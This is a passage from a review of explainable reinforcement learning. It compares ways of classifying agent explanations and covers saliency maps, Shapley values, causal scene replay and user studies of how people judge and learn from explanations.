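As Nashed and colleagues describe it, Russell and Santos's method seems to explain a reward rather than a choice of action. The F label correctly describes what the method cites, but a designer who relied on the label might expect the method to explain why the agent chose an action.

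The R label for Khan and colleagues' explanations is harder to defend, because their templates leave out the rewards. The definition sorts explanations by what they cite, so theirs are closer to V-type.

Nashed and colleagues' own V-type explanations have a similar problem, because they cite state factors. In discussing their results, Nashed and colleagues say that F-type and V-type explanations use the same underlying variables but present them differently. A strict reading of the definition would make both F-type. The two types do differ, but in when the cited facts hold rather than in the class of variable.

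The article's comparison of methods obscures some of these differences. It marks the whole framework as causal, including V-type explanations. It also leaves out Pouget's method and that of Sukkerd and colleagues, which Nashed and colleagues discuss elsewhere as a way to explain whole policies.

### Why the labels are still useful

The best reply to these objections is that the person asking for an explanation sees only the reasons in it. A power-plant trainee who reads that the generator is producing no electricity doesn't need to know that a program found this by comparing state values. The trainee can tell from the type of explanation to check the plant's current readings. Someone given a reward as the reason should check the objective instead, and someone given a probability should check the estimate behind it.

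For this purpose, the types don't have to be exclusive or complete. The sentence about D and its cost can have both R and T labels, and an explanation that cites the discount factor can have a new label. Nashed and colleagues claim only that the grouping is useful, and their framework doesn't require it.

This reply works well for sentences but less well for methods, because two F-type methods can cite different factors for the same action, as the battery example showed. Someone choosing between methods needs to know what each one explains and how it selects its reasons, as well as what it cites.

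### Other ways to sort the same methods

Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, first sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It then divides explanations of single actions into those that cite features of the current state and those that cite expected outcomes, such as future states or rewards.

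The survey also describes three earlier schemes. Puiutta and Veith separate local explanations of one decision from global explanations of a policy. They also separate agents that are understandable by design from those that need a separate explanation after training. Rajapakse and colleagues describe this kind of scheme as commonly used. Milani and colleagues sort explanations into three groups, covering feature importance, the learning process and the MDP, and long-term behaviour. Dazeley and colleagues distinguish explanations based on what the agent perceives from those based on its choice of action and the results.

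The table classifies the same three methods under each scheme. The first two rows follow the published classifications, and the other rows are based on the survey's descriptions of the schemes.

| Scheme | Elizalde | Khan | Juozapaitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashed and colleagues | State factors | Rewards | Rewards |
| *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | Feature importance | Probability of future states | Expected reward |
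| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance | Learning process and MDP | Learning process and MDP |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Perception | Action | Action |
| Puiutta and Veith | Local, after training | Local, after training | Local, partly by design |

Elizalde's method is easy to classify because it cites a fact about the present. The two published classifications disagree only on Khan's method, and the survey's fits the wording of the explanations better. Juozapaitis's method is only partly understandable by design, because the agent has to learn separate Q-values from the start but estimates them with neural networks in larger problems.

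Puiutta and Veith's scheme helps a designer decide when to add explanations, because a method that changes how the agent learns is hard to add later. But it groups Elizalde's method, which explains behaviour using a gauge reading, with Khan's, which uses an expected number of visits.

The main advantage of the four types is that they separate rewards from transition probabilities, whereas the other schemes have no group just for transitions. The survey, for example, places the POMDP explanations by Wang and colleagues under both current features and expected outcomes, because the templates cover observations, transition probabilities and rewards. That describes the method more fairly than the T label alone. But separate R and T labels on the individual sentences would be more helpful to an engineer who needs to know whether to correct the objective or the estimates.

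A shared classification would also make it easier to compare similar methods. Of the 238 papers in the survey that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

The scheme used in *SPOTting the Future* (2026) includes a type of explanation missing from the four, based on the data an agent learned from. Methods of this type measure how much each piece of training data contributed to the policy. This could matter for an agent like Yau and colleagues' second blackjack player, which learned from a small set of past games. The best explanation of its mistakes might be that those games were unrepresentative, but an MDP does not describe how an agent learned its policy.

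## Explaining learned policies whose model is hidden

Many agents learn by trial and error and end up as a neural network that takes in a description of the state and outputs an action. If such a network controlled the junction robot, we could still feed it a low battery reading and see whether it chose Left. But we could not look up the −40 beyond D or the 99% chance of reaching D, because the network has no entry for either, only numerical weights that training adjusted until the robot earned a high reward.

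Nashed and colleagues therefore rule out questions about a different world for neural policies. They say the calculations are technically possible, but the results would probably mean nothing to a person. This is true when developers have only the policy network, but they often also have a simulator, the code for the reward function, or a second network that estimates values.

| Type | What it needs | How to add it after training | How to build it in |
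|---|---|---|---|
| F | Inputs that mean something to people | Change the inputs and watch the action | Train on named variables instead of raw pixels |
| R | A reward split into named parts | Run the finished policy and total each part | Learn a separate Q-value for each part |
| T | A simulator or a learned world model | Learn a world model from recorded behaviour | Have the agent plan with a world model |
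| V | Estimates of state values | Run the finished policy and learn its average return from each state | Keep the value network that many training methods already produce |

Parts added after training describe what the policy achieves, which may differ from what the agent learned to predict. For example, the blackjack agent overestimated its chance of going bust.

Another problem is that a T-type explanation, such as "Because Right leads to D 99 times in 100", may not describe any step in the network's calculation. That probability still shaped the policy, because it determined what happened to the robot during training. A developer can test its influence by retraining the agent in a simulator with different probabilities, as Finkelstein and colleagues did. The test needs several retrained agents, because training involves chance and a single agent might act differently for unrelated reasons.

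### Saliency maps

F-type explanations may seem easy by comparison, but many networks take images as input, and a pixel makes a poor state factor. A saliency map is a common way around this. It colours the regions of an image that most affect the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, cover four kinds:

- **Jacobian maps** show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's scores for the actions.
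- **Perturbation maps** come from blurring one small patch at a time and measuring the change in the policy.
- **Object maps** come from finding whole objects, painting over each one and measuring the change in Q-values.
- **Attention maps** show how much weight the network gives to each part of the image.

The first three work on a finished network, while attention maps need a network with a suitable attention mechanism.

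Object maps can go wrong in the same way as Elizalde's method. They might highlight a picture of the junction robot's battery gauge, although the battery has no effect on the robot's choice.

Blurring and masking also produce images that would never appear in play, so the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it responds to real game images.

### Testing what the maps seem to show

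Among 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that based claims about an agent on saliency maps, with 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three such explanations. They used versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state and then redrew the picture to match, so the altered images were realistic.

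In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known explanation of trained agents is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support this explanation. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the tunnel should have stayed equally bright wherever it was. But it became fainter when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

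Atrey and colleagues' result shows that a tunnel's brightness on the map is poor evidence that the agent is aiming at it. Their conclusion that the agent does not aim at every possible tunnel goes a little too far, because they measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

Their second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways:

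- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned different amounts of reward under the four changes, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly differed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness were only 0.04 to 0.27. So the map correctly showed that the score affected the network, but the score's brightness did not show how much the agent's success depended on the score.

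The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the link between an enemy's distance and its brightness was weak and inconsistent. One enemy was slightly brighter when close and another when far away. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on brightness.

These tests support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to form hypotheses, then test each hypothesis by changing the game. The tests cover two games and one training method, so they don't show that every saliency map is misleading.

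### Shapley values for an action

When the inputs are named factors, Shapley values can measure how much each contributes to the agent's choice. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's payoff among its players. The factors are the players here, and the payoff is the probability of the action. With n factors in a set F, the Shapley value of factor i is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

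Here v(C) is the probability of the action when only the factors in C are known. The formula gives the average change in this probability when factor i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the factors one at a time.

Suppose the junction robot meets all eight combinations of position, service point and battery equally often. The chance that it goes Left is then:

| What we know | Chance of Left |
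|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| It is at the junction | 50% |
| There is no service point | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

Learning the position adds 25 percentage points to the chance of Left if we learn it before the service point and 50 if we learn it after, so its Shapley value is the average, 37.5 points, or 0.375. The service point has the same value, and the battery's value is zero because learning it never changes the chance of Left. The three values add up to 75 points, which is how much the chance of Left rises when we learn all three factors.

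The Shapley values for Right are all zero, because the robot never goes Right.

### Action, performance or predicted value

Researchers had already applied Shapley values to agents, often by running a standard software package on a policy or a value function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed that these two uses explain different things and that neither explains how well the agent performs. They added a third use, which measures how much reward the agent would lose if it had to act without some of the factors.

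We can calculate all three for the robot if we also assume that a repair is worth 5 at any service point and an attempted repair elsewhere is worth 0. As before, a low battery reduces every value by 20.

| Factor | Choice of Left | Performance | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| No service point | 0.375 | 1.17 | −1.75 |
| High battery | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To explain performance, the robot is assumed to act on partial information in its current state and normally in every other state. If it knows its position but not whether there is a service point, it goes Left half the time and otherwise attempts a useless repair, so its expected return is 1 instead of 2. Knowing the battery level would not help it choose an action, but an explanation of the value function would rank the battery level first because it is by far the best predictor of the robot's value.

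Explaining the predicted value can also give no credit to features that affect the agent's performance. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so the predicted value is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. In that position, the performance version gives the most credit to the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose.

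A factor can also affect an action without affecting performance. Suppose a car turns left when it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign explains the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. The first version is the right one for explaining why the agent took an action. The performance version would be more useful to an engineer deciding which sensors the agent needs.

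Shapley values can also divide credit among actions instead of factors. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does this to train agents. In one example, an agent's first move can lead to a coin toss that its last move cannot influence. The method gives the last move no credit, even if the agent wins. This could help explain an outcome, but it does not identify why the agent made a particular move.

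### What an agent would do without some of its inputs

A policy gives an action for a complete state, but calculating a Shapley value requires an assumption about what the agent would do if it observed only part of the state. This assumption can change the explanation. In a later paper, Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that turns right at a road sign showing a direction and a distance. If the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5. If the direction or the distance alone would be enough for the car to turn right, each gets 0.25.

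The usual solution is to average the policy over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the known factors, which avoids impossible states. For example, if the robot's map has no service points at junctions, only six combinations can occur. If those six are equally common, the position's share rises from 0.375 to 0.58 and the service point's falls to 0.08, because knowing that the robot is at the junction already rules out a service point.

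The drawback is that a factor can get credit for being correlated with another one. If the robot's battery were always high at junctions and usually low elsewhere, the battery would get some of the credit for Left, although the policy doesn't use it. Filling in the unknown factors as if they were independent gives an unused factor zero credit, but brings back the impossible states. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach, partly because neural networks tend to use every input to some extent. For an engineer who wants to know whether the policy uses a particular sensor, the second seems better despite its faults.

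### Estimating Shapley values in large problems

With n factors, an exact calculation has to consider 2<sup>n</sup> sets of known factors, which is more than a billion for 30 factors. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network learns to predict the policy's average action when some factors are unknown. A second learns to output the Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes one quick calculation.

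They tested the method on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 factors and 53 states, they could compare the estimates with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 would still mean being off by about 0.1 on average, which is a lot when several factors share the credit for one probability.

The largest version had 36 factors and at least 280 billion states. Training took about 1.9 million updates, roughly the same as for a version with 24 factors. Computing exact values was infeasible at that size, so the result shows that training stabilizes but not that the explanations are correct.

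Beechey and Şimşek also eliminated the first network by drawing one matching state at random at each training step. In the small game, this halved the training time and made the estimates more accurate.

Developers can add these explanation networks after the agent is trained or train them alongside it. If they are trained together, the explanations can lag behind a policy that is changing fast. Errors rose sharply when the explanation network got only one or two updates for each update of the agent, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. Nobody has yet tested these explanations on users.

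### Shapley values compared with MeanRESP

MeanRESP can also score the inputs of a neural policy, since it only needs the agent's action in altered states. Its scores are closely related to Shapley values. Both measure how often a factor makes a difference while other factors vary, but MeanRESP gives less weight to cases where many other factors must also change.

The junction robot's position has a Shapley value of 0.375 but a MeanRESP score of 0.5, which contradicts Nashed and colleagues' claim that a factor's Shapley value is never lower than its exact responsibility score. The MeanRESP score is 0.5 because one of the position's two possible values changes the action without any witness. Their proof averages over witness sets of every size, whereas the printed algorithm stops at the smallest set that works.

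When the researchers compared the original and updated versions of MeanRESP on 60 states from each of four environments, they also ran a standard Shapley method. Neural networks supplied the policies for highway driving and Lunar Lander, and value iteration supplied those for Taxi and blackjack. The table gives the correlation of each version's scores with the Shapley values:

| Environment | Original definition | Updated definition |
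|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the original version of MeanRESP agreed better with the Shapley method than with the updated version. The choice of a definition of cause can therefore affect the explanation as much as the choice between causes and Shapley values.

A listener hears only the top few factors, so the researchers also compared the lists of top-ranked factors. They counted the factors that appeared in one list but not the other, which means that swapping one factor for another counts as two:

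| Environment | Factors in each list | Original vs Shapley | Updated vs Shapley | Original vs updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 7 | 2.63 | 2.73 | 1.90 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Blackjack | 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Nashed and colleagues estimate that the lists' contents differ by about 10–20% on average. On the highway, a passenger would typically hear at least one different reason out of seven. Some of this difference may be sampling error, because they stopped MeanRESP after 1,000 samples but had found that its results settled after roughly 2,000. The comparison also can't show which method is right. That would require checking the listed factors against the agent's behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues did with saliency maps.

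### Finding causes by replaying the scene

A self-driving car's decision may depend on several other drivers, whose behaviour changes from moment to moment. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a structural causal model of such a scene would quickly become too large and would need frequent recalculation. The paper's method, CEMA, instead uses a simulator, which must be able to predict how the car and the other drivers would behave. CEMA doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

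In their example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain this, CEMA takes these steps:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate many ways in which it could have continued, and record whether the car changes lanes in each.
3. Compare the car's average rewards, such as its travel time, between the runs with a lane change and those without.
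4. Describe the other vehicles' behaviour in each time interval, and fit a simple statistical model that predicts from it whether the car changes lanes.

Step 3 explains the lane change by its purpose, which is to get the car to its goal sooner. Step 4 explains it by a cause in the surroundings, since the other vehicle is slower and braking. The explanation by purpose is R-type and needs a reward with labelled parts. The explanation by cause resembles an F-type one but covers a stretch of time instead of a single state. Although CEMA depends on a model of what happens next, neither explanation is T-type because neither cites a probability.

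The method follows Quillien and Lucas's theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and picking out whatever goes along with the outcome most often. That may make the explanations feel natural, but correlations can mislead even in a simulator. Suppose the car changes lanes only when the vehicle ahead brakes, and takes 50 seconds to arrive. When the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the car stays in its lane and takes 45 seconds. In step 3, changing lanes would appear to add 5 seconds, although staying behind the braking vehicle might have taken 70 seconds in total. It would be safer to compare only runs in which the traffic behaves alike, and to force the car to stay in its lane in some of them.

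Step 4 has a similar weakness. In an interval after the lane change, the other vehicles' behaviour may be a result of the lane change rather than a cause.

In simulated driving scenarios, the causes CEMA selected agreed with experts' explanations, even with many vehicles. People rated its explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) had reported correct causes in four scenarios in an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*.

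### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model reads text, such as instructions and the results of earlier commands, and writes its next action. It has no fixed list of state factors, but a developer could treat each instruction or result as one, remove it and see whether the next action changes. Because these agents often choose partly at random, the developer would need to run each version several times. If two messages both ask the agent to save a file, removing only one may not change the action, so the test would need a witness set, as it did for the obstacle and the red light.

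For these agents, a situation is especially hard to distinguish from a model of the world. Suppose an agent reads in its instructions that a command fails half the time, and therefore makes a backup first. The reason is a probability, which suggests a T-type explanation, but it is also part of the agent's input, so a developer can change it and observe the effect without retraining the agent, as with any other state factor. If the agent had learned during training that the command often fails, the developer would have no sentence in the input to edit.

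## How people judge the four types

People may not understand the reasons a method finds for an action, so Nashed and colleagues also tested their explanations on people in two online studies. Both used clips of a simulated car changing speed and lane on a highway according to an MDP policy. Participants in one study ranked explanations from different methods, while those in the other rated one explanation at a time, imagining that they were a passenger or a driver.

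### Ranking seven explanations

In the ranking study, 189 participants from the United States and Canada each watched three clips. After each clip, they read seven explanations of what the car had just done and ranked them by how well they felt each would help someone understand it. Four explanations came from the researchers' framework, one for each type. The other three came from the earlier methods of Elizalde (F-type), Khan (R-type) and Wang (T-type). All seven used the same "because" template.

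The researchers compared every pair of explanations with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of ranks tends to be higher than another. Seven explanations make 21 pairs, and in that many tests a few differences could look significant by chance. They therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 21, which gives 0.0024. (The article prints the starting threshold as 0.5, which must be a misprint.) The differences in this order all had p-values below 0.0001:

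| Place | Explanation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | New framework | F |
| 1 (tied) | New framework | V |
| 3 | Elizalde | F |
| 4 (tied) | New framework | R |
| 4 (tied) | New framework | T |
| 6 | Khan | R |
| 7 | Wang | T |

A tie means only that the test found no significant difference. The test is meant for separate groups of people, but the same people ranked all seven explanations, and moving one up pushes another down. The p-values are so small that a more suitable test would probably give the same order.

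For each of the three types that had an older method for comparison, people preferred the new framework's explanation. Nashed and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on causal reasoning to those based on heuristics. But Elizalde's explanations, which use no formal test for causes, ranked above the causal R-type and T-type ones. The V-type explanations had no older method for comparison, and the framework finds them by beam search rather than by its causal test. So what an explanation cited seems to have mattered at least as much as how the method found it.

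The number of reasons may also have affected people's preferences. In the article's example, the car moves to the right lane, and the older F-type explanation gives only one reason, that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation adds two more: the estimated time to a collision in the left lane was two seconds, and the right lane was empty. It is clearly better, but Elizalde's program picks a single factor by design. People may have preferred the causal explanation because it was fuller, regardless of how a program had found it. A fairer test would compare explanations with the same number of reasons from both methods.

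The last-place ranking of Wang's method is also hard to interpret, because the method was built for POMDPs and Nashed and colleagues had to adapt it to an agent that always knows its state and so has no uncertainty to report.

### Why F-type explanations came first

Nashed and colleagues also ranked the four types by each type's highest-ranked explanation. F-type came first and V-type second, with R-type and T-type tied for last (p = 0.00001, against a threshold of 0.0083 for six pairs). However, the framework's own F-type and V-type explanations had tied when compared directly.

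The scoring could account for this. F, R and T each had two explanations in the list, while V had only one. If people had ranked all seven at random, the better of the two F-type explanations would have ranked above the V-type one two-thirds of the time. Its average rank would have been about 2.7, compared with 4 for the V-type one. The result is therefore not evidence that people prefer F-type explanations to V-type ones.

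The other results by type are more convincing. V-type explanations did better than R-type and T-type ones despite having only one chance, and F-type explanations did better than both with the same number of chances as each. Perhaps people preferred explanations they could check against the clip, since they could see whether a lane was empty but not what reward the car got for using it.

Even so, the preferences were far from unanimous. The article's chart of how often one type beat another has a scale from about 0.3 to 0.7, so even the less popular type in a pair won roughly three times in ten. A designer who always gave F-type explanations would often give people an explanation they liked less than another.

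### Passengers and drivers

The second study had 199 participants. Some read that they were passengers who could not control the car or communicate with it. The others read that they were drivers who could press a key at any time to signal that they wanted to take over. The study used 12 pairs of a driving scenario and an explanation from the new framework. Each person saw eight pairs and rated on a five-point scale how each explanation affected their trust in and understanding of the car, and whether the explanation was necessary.

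For each type, the researchers compared the passengers' ratings with the drivers' using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a test for any difference between two distributions. Because they ran four tests, they used a significance threshold of 0.0125. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for V-type explanations (p = 0.0053). The next lowest p-value was 0.06, for R-type explanations.

Nashed and colleagues hypothesize that V-type explanations may communicate what the car intends to do, which could matter more to someone who can intervene. They don't say in their discussion which group gave the higher ratings. The p-value may also overstate the evidence, because each person gave about six ratings of each type, for two clips and three questions, and ratings by the same person are not independent.

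The researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take over after reading each explanation. In every scenario, drivers asked to take over least often after F-type explanations, and they seemed to ask most often after R-type ones. The results for T-type and V-type explanations varied with the scenario. The article reports no significance test for these differences.

Fewer requests to take over are not necessarily better, because a good explanation should make the driver want to take over when the car is about to make a mistake. An F-type explanation might reassure people by pointing to an empty lane, while an R-type one might reveal that the car's priorities differ from theirs. The study can't show whether either reaction was justified, because it didn't compare good driving with bad. Wang's experiment could show whether trust was justified, because some participants worked with a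 robot that was sometimes wrong.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The three ratings rose and fell together:

| Type | Trust and understanding | Trust and necessity | Understanding and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| R | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| T | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| V | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Nashed and colleagues argue that people nevertheless distinguish between understanding, trust and necessity. A correlation of 0.68 does leave more than half of the variation in one rating unexplained by the other. They also note that understanding didn't rise one for one with trust or necessity, but this is weaker evidence because careless or inconsistent answers would also flatten the relationship.

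The most common answer was "somewhat agree", but drivers were sharply divided over T-type explanations. Similar shares strongly agreed and strongly disagreed that these increased their trust and understanding, and almost nobody was neutral. Drivers' ratings of V-type explanations were mostly neutral or mildly positive.

Neither study found any link between people's preferences and their age, gender, driving habits or use of technology. Nashed and colleagues think this should give designers confidence that the results will hold in many settings. But all the participants were fluent English speakers recruited through one website, and none was in a real car. The researchers acknowledge the lack of realism and that self-reported trust is an unreliable measure.

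A less obvious limit is the small number of explanations tested. Each type had one wording per clip, so the second study represented each type with only three sentences. Ratings from nearly 200 people can show fairly precisely how those sentences were received, but not whether other sentences of the same type would do as well. One awkward phrase for a reward could lower the ratings of every R-type explanation of a clip. Testing several wordings of each explanation, over many more clips, would help more than recruiting more people.

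### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In both driving studies and in Khan's study of students, people judged explanations but never had to use them. Elizalde's trainee operators, by contrast, had to handle emergencies without the assistant. The difference matters because people can be satisfied with an explanation without learning anything from it.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) demonstrated this with 189 people who chose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security benefits. They practised on ten cases and then took a test without help. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group received no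 explanations.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly increased the bonus people earned for accuracy, but the reduction in average error fell just short of significance. People were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found that useful and empty explanations led to different test scores but similar survey answers.

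The driving studies didn't compare their explanations with empty ones, such as "The car changed lanes because this was the best action", so they can't show how much of the positive response came just from reading a reason.

People's sense of their own understanding is not much more reliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts into two groups. Highlighting on each chart showed which part had supposedly determined the answer, and the researchers controlled how much of the highlighting was correct. When all of it was correct, people predicted 69% of the answers correctly. When 55% of it was correct, they predicted 53%, which is close to guessing. Even then, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

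Ratings and accuracy were related only when the highlighting was completely correct, and even then the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. This is a problem for explanations of real agents, because readers usually can't tell how correct an explanation is. The AI in this experiment classified charts and didn't plan, so the figures may not apply to MDP agents, but there is no obvious reason why people would judge their own understanding more accurately when the agent is more complicated.

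### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson and colleagues directly tested how well people understood an agent. Their 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched it play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which area the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, reward bars showing the Q-value for each kind of reward, or both. The reward bars are a form of R-type explanation, while the saliency maps are closer to F-type because they show which features of the situation affected the Q-values.

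At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing saliency maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

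The reward bars also helped people find a flaw. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values while it was still trying random actions, some of which hit its own side. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen reward bars. Half of the participants had seen the bars, so the chance of this happening if the bars had made no difference was about 1 in 256.

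The evidence for a special benefit from saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen the maps, but a split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The explanations helped much less with predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved as the game went on. On some decisions that seemed counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing. On three others, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with none did best. The people with both may have had too much to read, since they ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

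So the group that described the agent best was not the best at predicting it. Baer and colleagues found that some people could also predict an AI well without being able to describe it. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct highlighting and predicted at least 16 of 20 answers, only 12 could say what the AI was looking for. An experiment that measures only one of these abilities can therefore miss a benefit or a failure in the other. Madumal's causal explanations did help people predict a StarCraft agent's actions.

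These results also make R-type explanations look more useful than the driving study did. The comparison is inexact because reward bars, unlike a single sentence, let people compare all the actions. Still, a developer looking for flaws should not avoid reward explanations just because people ranked them low.

### Recognising what an agent wants

Predicting one action correctly may not show that someone understands an agent's goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people situations from the game with explanations of an agent's decision and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

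| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often with it as with the video. They gave the list of expected rewards the lowest rating for understanding, but it produced the second-best results. Even when people were very confident in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 21% of the time.

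The result for expected rewards overstates how well people could identify the agents' goals. Half of the time, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. They could tell a reward from a penalty, but not what the agent was being rewarded for. Labelled rewards, like those in Anderson and colleagues' bars, might have helped, although a label such as "ghost eaten" would nearly give away the answer.

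The experiment had no group without explanations, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025) suggest in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the saliency maps did not help people with this question, while the videos helped a great deal.

In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen next in a small strategy game. All eight answers were correct when the players had a causal graph of how the numbers of different units affected one another, compared with four of eight when they had Shapley values instead. The Shapley condition also let them look back at earlier moments in the game, which should have been an advantage. The result is promising, but Zhang and colleagues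 call the evidence exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to establish the size of the benefit. One player also needed help to see that two opposing arrows in the graph meant a trade-off and not a contradiction.

### Explanations while people and agents work together

People who are working with an agent have less time to think about its explanations. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooking game with an agent that chose small tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot. Some people read or heard which task the agent had chosen, and others got no explanation.

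Teams with explanations scored 114 points on average and teams without them scored 125, a difference that was not significant. The experiment was too small to detect anything but large effects, so explanations may still make a difference. Most participants were also experienced gamers. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues found that short explanations of what an agent was doing helped novices but made experts perform worse. People rated the agent that explained itself more highly either way.

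In the cooking game, people who heard spoken explanations rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read the same words and 4.7 for those who received no explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because the agent chose a new task at every step, so it could announce one task and then do another. This mismatch was easier to notice when the agent spoke. Several people who had the written version didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment.

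This suggests a risk for V-type explanations, which people could also take as promises. A rating given straight after reading one would come before any disappointment at the agent ending up somewhere else. The driving studies collected only immediate ratings, and Nashed and colleagues say that studying how trust develops would need repeated interaction over a longer period.

### Choosing a test for each type

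Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, alongside what they think of it. Several of their tests suit particular types:

| Test | Most suitable type | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | F | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Choose a change to the state that would alter the action | F | The explanation may already contain the answer |
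| Identify the agent's overall goal | R | Researchers must train agents with several different goals |
| Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | V | There is no agreed definition of an intermediate goal |

Other suggested measures for agents that work with people are the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. The time people take is easy to record but varies for many reasons.

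Researchers could easily use the driving clips to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the car will do. After reading that the car changed lanes because the right lane was empty, people could predict what it would do in a different clip with traffic in both lanes. Asking about the original clip would be too easy because the explanation almost reveals the answer. Comparing the accuracy of these predictions with the rankings would show whether the explanations people prefer are also the most useful.

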